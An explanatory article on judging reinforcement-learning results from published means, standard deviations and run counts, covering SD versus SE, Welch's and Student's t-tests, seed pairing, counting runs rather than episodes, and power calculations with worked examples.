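# Comparing reinforcement-learning algorithms from published means and standard deviations, and what paired win-loss tests add

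## Runs, seeds, tasks and what a significance test asks

Reinforcement learning (RL) is machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error to maximize a numerical reward. Researchers who propose a new RL algorithm usually support it with a table with a row for each algorithm and a column for each task. Each cell gives an average score followed by "±" and a second number. Readers often have only these numbers to judge whether one algorithm beats another. Whether the numbers are enough depends on what the researchers repeated to get them, and how.

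### From a training run to a table cell

A task, or environment, is a problem such as playing one Atari game or making a simulated robot run. The program, called the agent, repeatedly receives an observation of the task, picks an action and gets a reward. The episode ends when the game is over, the robot has fallen or time is up, and its rewards add up to its return. An algorithm is the set of rules the agent uses to improve its behaviour from this experience, and a run is one complete training of an algorithm on one task. In *Empirical Design in Reinforcement Learning*, Patterson, Neumann and colleagues (2023) compare an algorithm to a subspecies of laboratory rat and the agents it produces to individual rats. One run is not enough to judge an algorithm, just as one rat's trip through a maze is not enough to judge its subspecies.

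Patterson and colleagues give two reasons why two runs of the same algorithm on the same task end with different scores. The agent is usually a neural network whose weights start at random values, so agents differ before they see any data. Each agent also generates its own data, so a different early action changes what the agent experiences, which changes what it learns and how it acts later.

A random seed is the number that starts the random-number generator behind these chance events. In a grid-world experiment in *Memory or a Clock?* (Reveron-Fonseca, 2026), the seed fixed the initial weights, the order of the training maps and the random choice of actions. A second run from the same seed on the same laptop gave bit-for-bit identical final weights. Reusing a seed does not always reproduce a run, however. *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* (Agarwal,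 Schwarzer and colleagues, 2021) points out that computations on graphics processors can vary even when the seed is the same.

Researchers summarize each run with one number, the run score. In *How Many Random Seeds?*, Colas, Sigaud and Oudeyer (2018) trained the DDPG algorithm on Half-Cheetah, a simulated two-dimensional runner. Their run score was the average return over the last 100 evaluation episodes, which are played to measure the agent's performance. Ten runs, each with a different seed, gave a mean score of 3690 and a standard deviation of 1086, usually written "3690 ± 1086".

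### Spread and precision

The mean is the sum of the run scores divided by their number, so scores of 2, 4 and 9 have a mean of 5. The standard deviation (SD) measures how far the scores typically lie from that mean. To compute it, square each score's distance from the mean, add up the squares, divide by the number of runs minus one, and take the square root. Here the distances are −3, −1 and 4, the squares add up to 26, and the SD is √(26/2), or about 3.6. (The "minus one" corrects for the fact that scores lie closer to their own mean than to the true one.)

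The standard error (SE) is the SD divided by the square root of the number of independent runs, here 3.6/√3, or about 2.1. *On Using Standard Deviation or Standard Error of the Mean* (Habibzadeh, 2025) explains that the SD describes the spread of the data, while the SE describes the precision of the mean. With more runs, the SD settles near its true value and the SE keeps shrinking. The ten DDPG runs have an SE of 1086/√10, or about 343, and forty runs with the same SD would have an SE of about 172.

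A confidence interval uses the SE to give a range for the true mean, the average over an endless supply of runs. If the run scores are roughly normal (bell-shaped), the 95% interval is the mean plus or minus the SE times a multiplier, which Patterson and colleagues give as 4.303 for three runs and 2.262 for ten. For the DDPG cell, that is 3690 ± 777, or roughly 2913 to 4467. The 95% means that if researchers repeated the whole experiment many times and computed a new interval each time, about 95% of the intervals would contain the true mean. An interval of one SE on either side of the mean has a much lower confidence level, 68% in large samples and only 58% with three observations, according to the statistics tutorial *Common misconceptions about data analysis and statistics*.

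With few seeds, the estimate of precision can also be wrong. In *CRAX*, Tomilin, Boustani and colleagues (2026) ran 20 seeds on each of eight tasks in a safe-RL benchmark. On average, the half-width of the 95% interval fell from about 90% of the mean with two seeds to 40% with three and 22% with five. Yet on two of the tasks, the interval was wider with 20 seeds than with three, because the first three runs happened to give similar results.

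### Testing a difference

A significance test starts from a null hypothesis, normally that the two algorithms have the same true mean and the observed gap is due to chance. The p-value is the probability of a gap at least as large as the observed one if the null hypothesis is true. If the p-value is below a threshold fixed in advance, usually 0.05, the researcher rejects the null hypothesis and calls the difference significant.

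Colas and colleagues compared two sets of five Half-Cheetah runs, both from the same implementation of DDPG. They used Welch's t-test, which divides the difference between two independent means by its standard error and allows the algorithms to have unequal variances. The difference was significant, with a p-value of 0.031, but it was a false positive because the null hypothesis was true by construction. The false-positive rate is how often such errors occur when there is no true difference. With a threshold of 0.05, it should be one in 20, provided that the data meet the test's assumptions.

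The calculation of a p-value assumes that no difference exists, so it cannot also give the probability that none exists. A p-value of 0.05 therefore does not mean there is a 5% chance that the claimed difference is false. Patterson and colleagues cite simulations in which, under sensible assumptions, the true error rate for a result with p = 0.05 was as high as 26%.

A two-sided test counts gaps in either direction as evidence against the null hypothesis, whereas a one-sided test counts only gaps in a direction the researcher chose beforehand. Suppose two algorithms have five runs each and equal SDs, and the gap between their means is twice the standard error of that gap. The two-sided p-value is about 0.08 and the one-sided p-value about 0.04, so only the one-sided result is significant at the customary 0.05 threshold. A researcher who picks the direction after seeing which algorithm came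 out ahead doubles the one-sided test's false-positive rate.

Power is the probability that a test detects a real difference of a given size. Colas and colleagues calculated it for two versions of DDPG with SDs of 1341 and 990 and an assumed true difference of 1382 points. A one-sided test had about 49% power with five runs per algorithm and 81% with ten. A non-significant result from five runs is very weak evidence that two algorithms are equally good, since the test would miss even this large difference about half the time.

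Agarwal and colleagues advise against significance tests altogether, because the tests give an all-or-nothing result and because even a trivial difference becomes significant with enough data. They prefer confidence intervals, which also show how large the difference might be. This is good advice about reporting, but it doesn't make up for a shortage of data. Someone who has only means and SDs needs much the same assumptions to compute an interval for the difference as to compute a p-value.

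### Episodes, runs and tasks

All of these formulas use the number of observations, and in RL it is easy to count the wrong thing as an observation. A researcher can run more evaluation episodes with a trained agent, train more agents on the same task, or add tasks. Each kind of repetition supports a different claim.

More evaluation episodes give a better estimate of how good one trained agent is, but little information about the algorithm, which might have produced a different agent from another seed. Reveron-Fonseca measured how much extra episodes help by replaying saved agents with fresh randomness. Evaluation noise accounted for 16% of the variance between seeds in final success for agents with a memory, and 37% for agents without one. Detecting a gap of five percentage points between the two kinds of agent with 80% power required 43 seeds with one evaluation per run, and 36 with three.

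The same point applies when the agent is a language model and the episodes are test questions. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) treats training seeds as the units of replication and warns that 200 evaluation questions do not count as 200 independent seeds. In the DDPG example, dividing the SD by the square root of 1,000, the number of episodes, instead of 10, the number of runs, would shrink the standard error from 343 to 34.

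More runs support a claim about the algorithm on that task. *RLDISCOVER* (2026), a study of algorithms written with the help of language models, tested one algorithm on MountainCar, where a car must build up momentum to climb a hill. Each run either solved the task with a score of about −130 or failed with a score of exactly −200. The first three seeds included two failures and averaged −178.6, while ten seeds averaged −144.9. Evaluating the first three agents for longer would not have shown that their average was unrepresentative.

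More tasks support a claim about how the algorithm performs across problems of that kind. *Imitation Dominates Reinforcement* (2026) compares ways of giving feedback to language models on 40 tasks per benchmark, with three seeds per condition. The analysis averages over the seeds and treats the 40 tasks as the observations, because tests within a single task would have very low power with three seeds. This suits a claim about performance across tasks, but not a claim about any single task.

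Extra seeds cannot replace extra problems either. Reveron-Fonseca needed 21 seeds to estimate the advantage of memory to within five points on a fixed set of 64 test maps, but 178 seeds for an estimate that also covered new maps. Even the estimate for new maps assumes that the 64 maps are a fair sample of the possible ones. Benchmark tasks are rarely a fair sample, since people choose them for convenience or tradition. Patterson and colleagues compare generalising from Atari games to all environments with generalising from a few draws from a biased distribution.

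### How a summary loses the pairing

The researcher must also choose between independent and paired runs. In an independent design, each algorithm has its own seeds, and no run of one corresponds to any run of the other. *A Hitchhiker's Guide to Statistical Comparisons of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (Colas, Sigaud and Oudeyer, 2019) treats this as the normal situation in RL. In a paired design, the researcher runs both algorithms from each seed and analyses the differences. Patterson and colleagues favour pairing because a seed may, for example, give both agents a difficult starting position, which lowers both scores but may hardly change the difference between them.

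Here are five invented pairs of run scores.

| Seed | Algorithm A | Algorithm B | A − B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 52 | 49 | 3 |
| 2 | 61 | 56 | 5 |
| 3 | 70 | 66 | 4 |
| 4 | 79 | 76 | 3 |
| 5 | 88 | 83 | 5 |

The scores vary widely from seed to seed, but A wins on every seed by a similar margin. The differences have a mean of 4 and an SD of 1, and a two-sided t-test on them gives a p-value of about 0.0009. Now suppose a paper prints only the summary statistics.

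| | Mean ± SD (5 runs) |
|---|---|
| Algorithm A | 70.0 ± 14.2 |
| Algorithm B | 66.0 ± 13.9 |

The gap is still 4, but a reader can only compare it with the spread of each algorithm's scores. Welch's t-test gives a p-value of about 0.67, which is no evidence of a difference. No other calculation can recover the earlier paired result from the means and SDs alone. If the order of B's scores is reversed, so that seed 1 has 83 and seed 5 has 49, the means and SDs stay the same, but the differences become −31, −15, 4, 23 and 39, and the paired test gives a p-value of about 0.77. The same means and SDs are therefore compatible with very strong evidence of a difference and with none. The paired result depends on the seed correlation, the degree to which the two algorithms' scores rise and fall together across seeds, which cannot be calculated from two means and two SDs.

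Often the runs were not paired in the first place. *When Does Pairing Seeds Reduce Variance?* (2025) describes the typical practice in learning-based simulators as running each algorithm on independently sampled seeds and reporting aggregates.

Tests that pair results by task can often be run from a published table even when tests that pair by seed cannot. If the five rows above were five games, and each entry the mean of several runs, a paper would normally print every row. A reader could then calculate the difference between the algorithms in each game, and count wins and losses or rank the differences by size.

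### Why later researchers have only the table

The simplest remedy would be to get the scores from the old runs. Huang, Gallouédec and colleagues (2024) write in *Open RL Benchmark* that the complete raw data behind learning curves are rarely available. For example, the developers of Cleanba, a new implementation of the IMPALA algorithm, reran the older implementations themselves because the original work came without raw results and later replications had shared only smoothed curves for some Atari games. Similarly, *Pretraining Representations for Data-Efficient Reinforcement Learning* (2021) gives uncertainty estimates only for its own experiments because earlier papers had not reported scores for individual runs.

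Rerunning the old algorithms takes a lot of computation. Agarwal and colleagues estimate that five runs on each of more than 50 Atari games take over 1,000 days of GPU time under the standard protocol. For some projects, even repeating their own experiments takes too much computation. *ToolSearcher* (2026), which uses RL to improve how language models select tools, reports no error bars, citing the computation required.

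A rerun may also fail to match the published baseline. *Deep Reinforcement Learning that Matters* (2017) tested the algorithm TRPO with the same settings in two codebases. On Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, the average return was 2021 in the first codebase and 2965 in the second. On Half-Cheetah, the first did better, with 3576 against 1046. A researcher who reran TRPO in only one codebase would have a score for every run, but those scores might come from a version that behaves quite differently from the one used for the published results.

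By 2024 Huang and colleagues had collected nearly 25,000 tracked runs that anyone can download, and faster simulators have made 20 seeds per task practical on some benchmarks. But an open archive helps only if it contains the algorithm, task and version the reader wants to compare.

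## What the published ± measures and how to extract usable numbers

Before testing results from a published table, a reader has to know what the number after each ± measures and how many independent runs produced it, but the table often omits both.

### What the ± stands for

Researchers use ± for several quantities. *RL-IF* (2026), on tracing how training data influence an RL agent, reports standard errors in its tables. *Dyna-Style Safety Augmented Reinforcement Learning* (2026) puts 99% confidence intervals around its curves. *Fuz-RL* (2026) has standard deviations in its figures and "variance metrics" in its tables. The table values are probably the same standard deviations, but if they are variances, readers need to take the square root to get standard deviations.

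If a paper defines its ±, the definition is usually in the caption or the appendix on experimental details. Papers in the NeurIPS conference format also end with a checklist worth checking. Under the version in *SEAR* (2026), authors should make clear whether an error bar is an SD or an SE, how they calculated it, and which source of variation it captures.

Many papers fall short of that standard. Gorsane, Mahjoub and colleagues (2022), in *Towards a Standardised Performance Evaluation Protocol for Cooperative MARL*, reviewed 75 papers on RL with several cooperating agents. A third of them gave no proper measure of uncertainty, and many didn't report the number of evaluation runs. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, complain that papers on language-model agents too rarely state the number of runs behind a success rate.

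If no definition turns up, the safest course is to repeat the calculation under each plausible meaning and see whether the conclusion changes.

### Converting between SD, SE and interval

With n independent runs, the conversions are:

- SE = SD / √n
- SD = SE × √n
- SE = half-width of the confidence interval / multiplier

The multiplier should be the one the researchers used, even if they should have used another. For a 95% interval it is 1.96 under the normal approximation, but 2.776 for five runs under the t-distribution, which allows for the uncertainty in an SD estimated from few runs. *Dyna-Style Safety Augmented Reinforcement Learning* uses the normal approximation with ten seeds, so its half-widths are 2.576 standard errors. (For normal scores, such an interval has a true confidence level of about 97%, not 99%.)

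Some software computes the population SD, which divides by n instead of n − 1. Multiplying it by √(n/(n − 1)) gives the usual SD.

Take an invented cell, 3000 ± 200 from five runs.

| If the 200 is | SE | SD |
|---|---|---|
| an SD | 89 | 200 |
| a population SD | 100 | 224 |
| an SE | 200 | 447 |
| a 95% half-width, t-distribution | 72 | 161 |
| a 95% half-width, normal approximation | 102 | 228 |

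Bootstrap intervals, which come from resampling the runs, can be converted to standard deviations only roughly. They may be lopsided, and Agarwal and colleagues found them too narrow with three runs.

The most serious mistake is reading an SE as an SD. Suppose a second algorithm scored 2600 ± 200, also from five runs. If both algorithms' ± values are SDs, Welch's t is 400/√(200²/5 + 200²/5), or 3.16, and the two-sided p-value is about 0.013. If they are SEs, t is 400/√(200² + 200²), or 1.41, and the p-value is about 0.20. Treating SEs as SDs means dividing by √n a second time, which inflates t by a factor of √n (2.24 for five runs, 3.16 for ten). The opposite mistake shrinks t by the same factor and can hide a real difference.

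Mistaking an SD for a 95% interval causes a smaller error with five runs than with three, because the half-width of a 95% t-interval is 1.24 SDs with five runs and 2.48 SDs with three.

A reader with SEs can compute t without knowing n, but needs n to judge whether t is significant. If the SDs are equal, t must exceed 2.78 with three runs per algorithm, or 2.31 with five, to be significant at the 0.05 level. *RL-IF* gives the number of seeds only as "at least 3".

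### Counting runs, not episodes

In these formulas, n is the number of separate training runs behind one cell. A reported number of seeds may not be n, because researchers also seed their evaluation episodes. *Fuz-RL* describes its evaluation as "10 episodes with 10 different random seeds", which could mean ten trained agents or one agent tested ten times.

Even a paper that describes its design fully may use the wrong n in its tests. In *Maximum diffusion reinforcement learning*, Berrueta, Pinosky and Murphey (2023) compared their new algorithm, MaxDiff RL, with NN-MPPI and SAC on tasks such as a simulated swimmer. They trained each algorithm from ten seeds and ran 100 episodes with each resulting policy (the agent's rule for choosing actions). They then entered all 1,000 returns per algorithm into Welch's t-test. Of the 20 comparisons they made this way, 19 had p-values below 0.001.

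A gap of 0.15 SDs is enough for p < 0.001 with 1,000 independent observations per algorithm, but with ten, even p < 0.05 requires a gap of 0.94 SDs. Running 100 episodes of one policy does not give 100 independent observations of the algorithm.

A variance formula shows how much this matters. Let B be the variance between policies, W the variance between episodes of the same policy, R the number of policies and E the number of episodes per policy. The variance of the overall mean is

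B/R + W/(R × E).

Treating every episode as independent gives (B + W)/(R × E) instead. The correct variance is larger by a factor of 1 + (E − 1)b, where b = B/(B + W) is the share of the variance that lies between policies. For ten policies with 100 episodes each:

| Share of variance between policies (b) | Independent returns that 1,000 are worth | Factor by which the SE is too small |
|---|---|---|
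| 1% | 503 | 1.4 |
| 10% | 92 | 3.3 |
| 50% | 20 | 7.1 |
| 100% | 10 | 10 |

Even in the 10% row, the estimate of B comes from ten policies, so a t-test should not use degrees of freedom based on 92 observations.

Berrueta and colleagues report that MaxDiff RL performed almost identically across seeds on the swimmer, which would make b small for that algorithm. But NN-MPPI varied a lot between seeds, and the test also depends on its variance. The published SD pools all 1,000 returns, so a reader cannot separate B from W. The study's data are in a public repository, so a reader could average each policy's 100 returns and run the test on ten scores per algorithm.

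The same study used the right n when testing its "single-shot" experiments, where each agent learns in one continuous attempt without resets. Berrueta and colleagues compared ten scores per algorithm, one from each run. All 12 comparisons were significant at the 0.05 level, and the largest p-value was 0.015. These experiments therefore provide stronger evidence for MaxDiff RL than the ones with 1,000 returns.

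### When there is only one training run

The problem is more severe when every evaluation uses the same trained agent. In *CORD*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained language-model agents with both RL and distillation, in which a teacher guides the model word by word. CORD is a rule for combining the two learning signals when they conflict. The researchers trained each version from one seed and tested the final agent four times, with some randomness in its choice of words.

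The ± in the CORD results is the population SD of the four test passes, and the paper states that it does not estimate variation across training seeds. On ALFWorld, a set of household tasks in text form, adding CORD to one training recipe raised success from 65.0 ± 2.6% to 80.9 ± 1.6%. Welch's test on the four passes gave a p-value of 0.00029, which is strong evidence that one trained agent is better than the other. A t-test can't compare the training methods, because each has only one training run.

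*What Broke & Why* (2026), on RL for language models, gives sample-size figures that imply an SD of about five percentage points between runs with different training seeds. If the agents in the CORD study varied that much, the difference between two single runs would have an SE of √2 × 5, or about seven points. CORD's ALFWorld gains of 1.5 and 3.9 points with the other two recipes would then be well under one standard error, while the 15.9-point gain would be about 2.2 standard errors. The five-point figure comes from a different setting, so this is only a rough guide.

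Researchers often use such designs because full RL training is expensive. For this reason, *Focal Reward* (2026), another study of language models, averages over several evaluation runs but does not repeat every training run. The repeated evaluations are still useful. Bjarnason and colleagues tested coding agents ten times each on 500 software-repair tasks without retraining them, and each agent's best and worst success rates differed by 2.2 to 6.0 points. A single evaluation could therefore show an apparent gain of two or three points by luck.

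### Separating seeds, maps and evaluation noise

Reveron-Fonseca measured these sources of variation separately in the XLand-MiniGrid audit. The agent sees part of a small grid and has 32 steps to pick up a red ball. Reveron-Fonseca trained two types of neural network, an LSTM, which has memory, and an MLP, which does not. Both used the same 30 seeds, for 60 runs in total. Each final agent played 64 fixed test maps once for its score, then played them three more times with fresh randomness.

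The LSTM succeeded on 84.0% of the maps on average, with an SD of 8.7 points across seeds, and the MLP on 58.9%, with an SD of 8.2. The LSTM was ahead on 29 seeds and tied on the other. To find out where the variation came from, Reveron-Fonseca used an extended version of the formula above:

variance of the mean = S/s + I/(s × m) + N/(s × m × r)

Here s, m and r are the numbers of seeds, maps and evaluations per map. S is the variance between seeds, I is the variance from some seeds doing better on particular maps, and N is the evaluation noise. For the MLP, with each episode scored 0 or 1, S was 0.0032, I was 0.0184 and N was 0.1313. With 64 maps and one evaluation per map, the three terms contribute 0.0032, 0.0003 and 0.0021 per seed, so S contributes the most even though N is the largest variance. More evaluations per map shrink only the last term, while more seeds shrink all three.

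In the audit's data, treating test episodes as independent would also understate the SE. The LSTM's 30 runs contain 1,920 test episodes, which give an SE of 0.84 points if treated as independent, while the 30 run scores give 1.59. The 1,920 episodes are therefore equivalent to only about 530 independent ones. For the MLP, the two SEs are closer, at 1.12 points from episodes and 1.50 from runs.

For a claim about new maps, the squared SE also includes the variance between maps divided by the number of maps. For the MLP, this term alone gives an SE of 3.8 points, which more seeds would not reduce.

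The choice of run score matters too, because a table that gives the percentage of seeds that solved a task may be much noisier than one that gives average success. Reveron-Fonseca also recorded whether each run "acquired" the task, meaning that its success rate reached 75% at two consecutive checks during training. 26 of the 30 LSTM runs acquired the task and no MLP run did, but when Reveron-Fonseca replayed the saved agents, the verdict changed for 8 of the 30 LSTM runs. Evaluation noise accounted for 76% of the variance in the verdict and 16% of the variance in the LSTM's final success rate.

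### Whether two papers' numbers are comparable

The correct SD and n are not enough to compare two algorithms that were evaluated on different tests. This is a particular risk when the numbers come from separate papers.

The task version, training length and episode time limit can all change a score. Gorsane and colleagues collected published results for the algorithm QMIX on one StarCraft map and found large discrepancies. Differences in game version and training time explained some of them, but papers that matched on both still disagreed. Patterson and colleagues ran one algorithm on Mountain Car with episodes cut off after 200, 500 or 10,000 steps. Short limits raised the average score and reduced the variance because they capped how badly an agent could do.

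Papers also differ in which score they take from a run. Some use the agent's score at the end of training, while others use the best score it reached along the way, which is higher partly by luck. On a benchmark of 26 Atari games, Agarwal and colleagues found that this choice could matter more than the choice of algorithm. The paper that introduced CURL used a best-score method. When Agarwal and colleagues scored DER, an older algorithm, the same way, it scored far higher than CURL's published results.

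Atari papers often rescale scores so that a random player gets 0 and an average human gets 1. The rescaled score is (score − random)/(human − random), and the SD must be divided by the same denominator. If the random score is 200 and the human score is 1,200, then 900 ± 150 becomes 0.70 ± 0.15. If two papers use different reference scores, their results must be converted back to raw scores before they are compared.

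Tuning is harder to check from a table. Most algorithms have hyperparameters, settings such as the learning rate that the researcher chooses. *Hyperparameters in Reinforcement Learning and How To Tune Them* (2023) recommends giving every method the same tuning budget and using different seeds for tuning and for the final test. Otherwise, the winning settings may score well partly by luck on the tuning seeds, and an algorithm given more tuning attempts has more chances of a lucky score.

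A single table can mix protocols, as one does in the CORD study. Its results on WebShop, a simulated shopping task, use 500 test tasks, but some baselines come from an earlier paper that used 128. Yu and colleagues mark the borrowed numbers and warn against direct comparison. Their reruns of the older training recipes, with and without CORD, allow a fairer comparison because they use the same tasks and settings.

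Agents evaluated on the same test may still have different information. In the XLand-MiniGrid audit, Reveron-Fonseca added the current time step to the input of a memory-free network the same size as the LSTM, and it came within 3.3 points of the LSTM on new maps. The original gap was statistically solid, but most of it came from the LSTM's ability to keep track of time rather than from remembering the maze.

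### Arithmetic checks

Simple arithmetic can sometimes reveal what an undefined ± means, or expose a misprint.

If scores must lie between a and b, their mean m limits how spread out they can be. The SD of n runs cannot exceed

√((m − a)(b − m) × n/(n − 1)).

The spread is greatest when every run gets either the lowest or the highest possible score. For a mean success rate of 95% from five runs, the SD can be at most √(95 × 5 × 5/4), or 24.4 points, and the SE at most 24.4/√5, or 10.9. The ± in 95 ± 15 could therefore be an SD but not an SE. The ± in 95 ± 30 is too large for either, so it must be a confidence interval or a mistake. If the mean plus the SD exceeds 100%, this suggests that the scores are skewed and is not in itself an error.

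A published minimum and maximum limit the SD more tightly, since it cannot exceed half the range times √(n/(n − 1)). Bjarnason and colleagues report 31.4 ± 1.0% for one agent over ten evaluations, with scores from 28.8% to 32.4%. If the 1.0 were an SE, the SD would be 3.2. But with a range of 3.6 points, the SD cannot be above 1.9, so the 1.0 must be an SD, as the paper states.

Success rates can also take only certain values. Four passes over 500 WebShop tasks make 2,000 attempts, so any average must be a multiple of 0.05%. All 12 averages in the CORD study's comparison of projection rules, such as 59.35% and 61.85%, pass this check.

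Other papers can also help identify an undefined ±. Suppose one paper gives an SD of 1,000 for ten runs of an algorithm, and another prints ± 320 without defining it for the same algorithm, task and number of runs. Since 1,000/√10 is about 316, the second number is probably an SE, though a different implementation could also explain the difference.

When a paper reports p-values, a reader can try to reproduce them. For the CORD result of 65.0 ± 2.6 against 80.9 ± 1.6, treating the ± values as ordinary SDs from four passes gives a p-value of about 0.00014. Treating them as population SDs and correcting for that gives about 0.00028, close to the published 0.00029. The same method can reveal the n used in a test. If a paper trained ten agents but its p-value can be reproduced only with n = 1,000, the researchers used the number of episodes as the sample size.

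## Testing the difference directly from means, standard deviations and run counts

A reader can test the difference between two algorithms with a calculator, using each algorithm's mean, standard deviation and number of runs. The test assumes that the runs are independent and that their scores are roughly normal, which training runs often violate.

### Welch's test from six numbers

Call the means m₁ and m₂, the SDs s₁ and s₂, and the numbers of runs n₁ and n₂. The squared standard errors of the two means are a = s₁²/n₁ and b = s₂²/n₂. For independent means, these squares add up, so the standard error of the difference is √(a + b). Welch's t is the gap between the means measured in these standard errors:

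t = (m₁ − m₂) / √(a + b)

The p-value comes from the t-distribution, which has thicker tails than a normal curve. Its degrees of freedom determine how thick they are, and Welch's test sets them at

df = (a + b)² / (a²/(n₁ − 1) + b²/(n₂ − 1))

The result need not be a whole number. It is largest, at n₁ + n₂ − 2, when both algorithms have the same SD and the same number of runs. If one algorithm contributes nearly all the uncertainty, the degrees of freedom fall towards that algorithm's number of runs minus one, because the other algorithm's runs add almost no information about the size of the error.

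The 95% confidence interval for the true difference is

(m₁ − m₂) ± t* × √(a + b)

where t* is the value that a t-distribution with those degrees of freedom exceeds, in one direction or the other, 5% of the time. The interval excludes zero exactly when the two-sided p-value is below 0.05.

Colas and colleagues compared two versions of DDPG on Half-Cheetah, one that explores by adding noise to the agent's actions and one that adds noise to the network's parameters. Over ten runs each, the mean was 3690 (SD 1086) for action noise and 5323 (SD 1454) for parameter noise.

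| Step | Result |
|---|---|
| Gap between the means | 5323 − 3690 = 1633 |
| Squared standard errors | 1086²/10 = 117,940 and 1454²/10 = 211,412 |
| Standard error of the gap | √329,351 = 574 |
| t | 1633/574 = 2.85 |
| Degrees of freedom | 16.7 |
| Two-sided p-value | 0.011 |
| One-sided p-value | 0.006 |
| 95% interval for the gap | 1633 ± 2.11 × 574, or about 420 to 2846 |

This is good evidence that parameter noise helps on Half-Cheetah, but the size of the benefit is very uncertain. The interval for the difference runs from 11% to 77% of the action-noise mean.

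### Why the run scores would give the same result

The t-test uses the run scores only to calculate the means and SDs. Published means, SDs and run counts therefore give the same t, degrees of freedom and p-value as the original scores, apart from rounding.

In Python, SciPy's *ttest_ind_from_stats* runs the test from a summary. Its documentation includes an example with 13 scores in one group and 11 in the other. The function for raw scores and the function for summaries both return a t of 0.905 and a p-value of 0.375. For the DDPG comparison, the call is

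`ttest_ind_from_stats(5323, 1454, 10, 3690, 1086, 10, equal_var=False)`

Without the last argument, SciPy runs Student's test, which assumes equal variances. The function expects sample SDs (computed with n − 1), not population SDs. It returns t and the p-value, but the confidence interval takes one more line of arithmetic.

Rounding is harmless when a paper prints scores like 3690 and 5323, but it can make a test unreliable when scores are printed to one decimal place. Suppose two algorithms score 0.9 ± 0.1 and 0.8 ± 0.1 over five runs each. The printed values give a p-value of 0.15. The unrounded values could be 0.94 ± 0.06 and 0.76 ± 0.06, with a p-value of 0.0015, or 0.86 ± 0.14 and 0.84 ± 0.14, with a p-value of 0.83. When scores are rounded this coarsely, the reader should repeat the test with the most and least favourable values that round to the printed ones.

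### Student's equal-variance test

Student's t-test is the older of the two. NIST's *T TEST*, a manual page from the US standards institute, gives the formulas for both tests. Student's test first merges the two SDs into a pooled SD,

s = √(((n₁ − 1)s₁² + (n₂ − 1)s₂²) / (n₁ + n₂ − 2))

and then uses s√(1/n₁ + 1/n₂) as the standard error of the difference, with n₁ + n₂ − 2 degrees of freedom.

When both algorithms have the same number of runs, Student's and Welch's tests give the same t and differ only in their degrees of freedom. For the DDPG comparison, Student's test has 18 degrees of freedom and Welch's has 16.7, and both give a p-value of 0.011.

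Welch's and Student's tests can give very different p-values when the run counts differ. Suppose a new algorithm has five runs with an SD of 1500, an older one has 20 runs with an SD of 500, and their means differ by 1200. Welch's test gives a p-value of about 0.15 and Student's test gives 0.005. Student's test uses a pooled SD, which gives more weight to the older algorithm's 20 runs and is therefore far below the new algorithm's SD of 1500. Welch's test has only 4.2 degrees of freedom here, close to the four that the new algorithm's five runs provide.

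In Bittmann's simulations, Welch's test was among the best of several ways to compare two means, and Student's t-test was less accurate than Welch's when the variances differed. Welch's test performs almost as well as Student's when the variances are equal, so there is no good reason to start with Student's.

### A published p-value that does not match

For the ten-run comparison of DDPG versions, Colas and colleagues report a p-value of 0.0037 from Welch's test, but the same test on their reported means and SDs gives 0.011. A blog version from Colas's research group, the Flowers team, also gives 0.0037. Neither version lists the individual run scores or shows the calculation.

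The likely explanations don't account for the discrepancy. A one-sided test gives p = 0.006. Using a normal curve instead of the t-distribution gives p = 0.0044 two-sided and p = 0.0022 one-sided. Rounding of the means and SDs can change t by only about 0.1%.

The paper also leaves unclear whether the p-value is one-sided or two-sided. It defines a two-sided test as counting only one tail and comparing it with half the usual threshold, so the number to report would be 0.006. But for an earlier pilot with five runs per version, which gave 3523 ± 1341 and 4905 ± 990, the paper reports a p-value of 0.1, close to the 0.104 from an ordinary two-sided Welch's test.

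Colas and colleagues also calculated a bootstrap interval of 732 to 2612 for the ten-run gap. Resampling scores with the published SDs should give a wider interval, roughly 570 to 2700. Both the p-value and the reported interval would make more sense if the tested scores varied less than the published SDs indicate, but this is a guess, and checking it would require the run scores.

The mismatch doesn't change the verdict at the 0.05 threshold, but it reverses it at 0.01. Colas and colleagues recommend a threshold stricter than 0.05, and a simple correction for testing five tasks would require 0.01. Recomputing a published p-value takes a minute and is worth doing before relying on it. If the two values disagree, the recomputed one is safer to quote, together with the means, SDs and run counts behind it, because other readers can verify it.

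### Power and the number of runs

How many runs an experiment needs depends on the size of the true gap and on how much the scores vary.

In a two-sided test at the 0.05 level, the observed gap is significant if it reaches about 1.96 standard errors. If the true gap were exactly that large, the observed gap would fall short half the time. For 80% power, the true gap must be another 0.84 standard errors larger, or 2.80 in total, because a normal variable falls more than 0.84 standard deviations below its mean 20% of the time.

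If both algorithms have the same SD, σ, and n runs each, the standard error of the gap is σ√(2/n). Setting the true gap, Δ, to 2.80 of these and solving for n gives

n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × σ²/Δ²

or about 16 × (σ/Δ)². Halving the gap quadruples the number of runs. If the algorithms have different SDs, σ₁² + σ₂² replaces 2σ².

Verma (2026), in *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, applies this formula to language models. (This is the guide subtitled *What Broke & Why*.) The SD between training seeds in the guide's experiments was about 0.05, or five percentage points, which leads to these requirements for 80% power in a two-sided test at the 0.05 level:

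| True gain | Seeds per algorithm |
|---|---|
| 5 points | 16 |
| 3 points | 44 |
| 2 points | 99 |

Verma observes that many published gains are around two points and that almost nobody runs a hundred seeds. The figures hold only for a standard deviation of five points, measured across independent training runs rather than across checkpoints of a single run.

The formula slightly underestimates the number of runs needed because it uses the normal curve. With Welch's test, detecting a gain of one SD takes 17 runs per algorithm instead of 16, and detecting a gain of two SDs takes six instead of four.

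Three seeds are far too few to detect a five-point gain reliably. A caption in the guide describes such a gain as defensible with three seeds, but in the accompanying table that combination is only "suggestive", and "defensible" is used for 16 seeds. The table is right, because with three seeds per algorithm and an SD of five points, the test has only about 16% power to detect a true five-point gain. If the observed SDs are also five points, the observed gain has to exceed 11 points to be significant, so a significant result is likely to exaggerate the true gain.

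These requirements apply to planning an experiment. Once the results are in, a smaller observed gain can be significant. With 16 seeds and SDs of five points, a gain of 3.6 points is enough.

Reducing the SD can be more efficient than adding runs, because the number of runs needed depends on the square of the SD. Verma compared training with weights stored in 4-bit format and in the standard 16-bit format. The SD between seeds was about three times smaller with 4-bit weights, so supporting the same claim required six or seven seeds instead of 56.

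The pilot by Colas and colleagues found a gap of 1382 points. With ten runs, a one-sided test has 81% power to detect a gap of that size, but a two-sided test has only about 69% and needs 13 runs to reach 80%.

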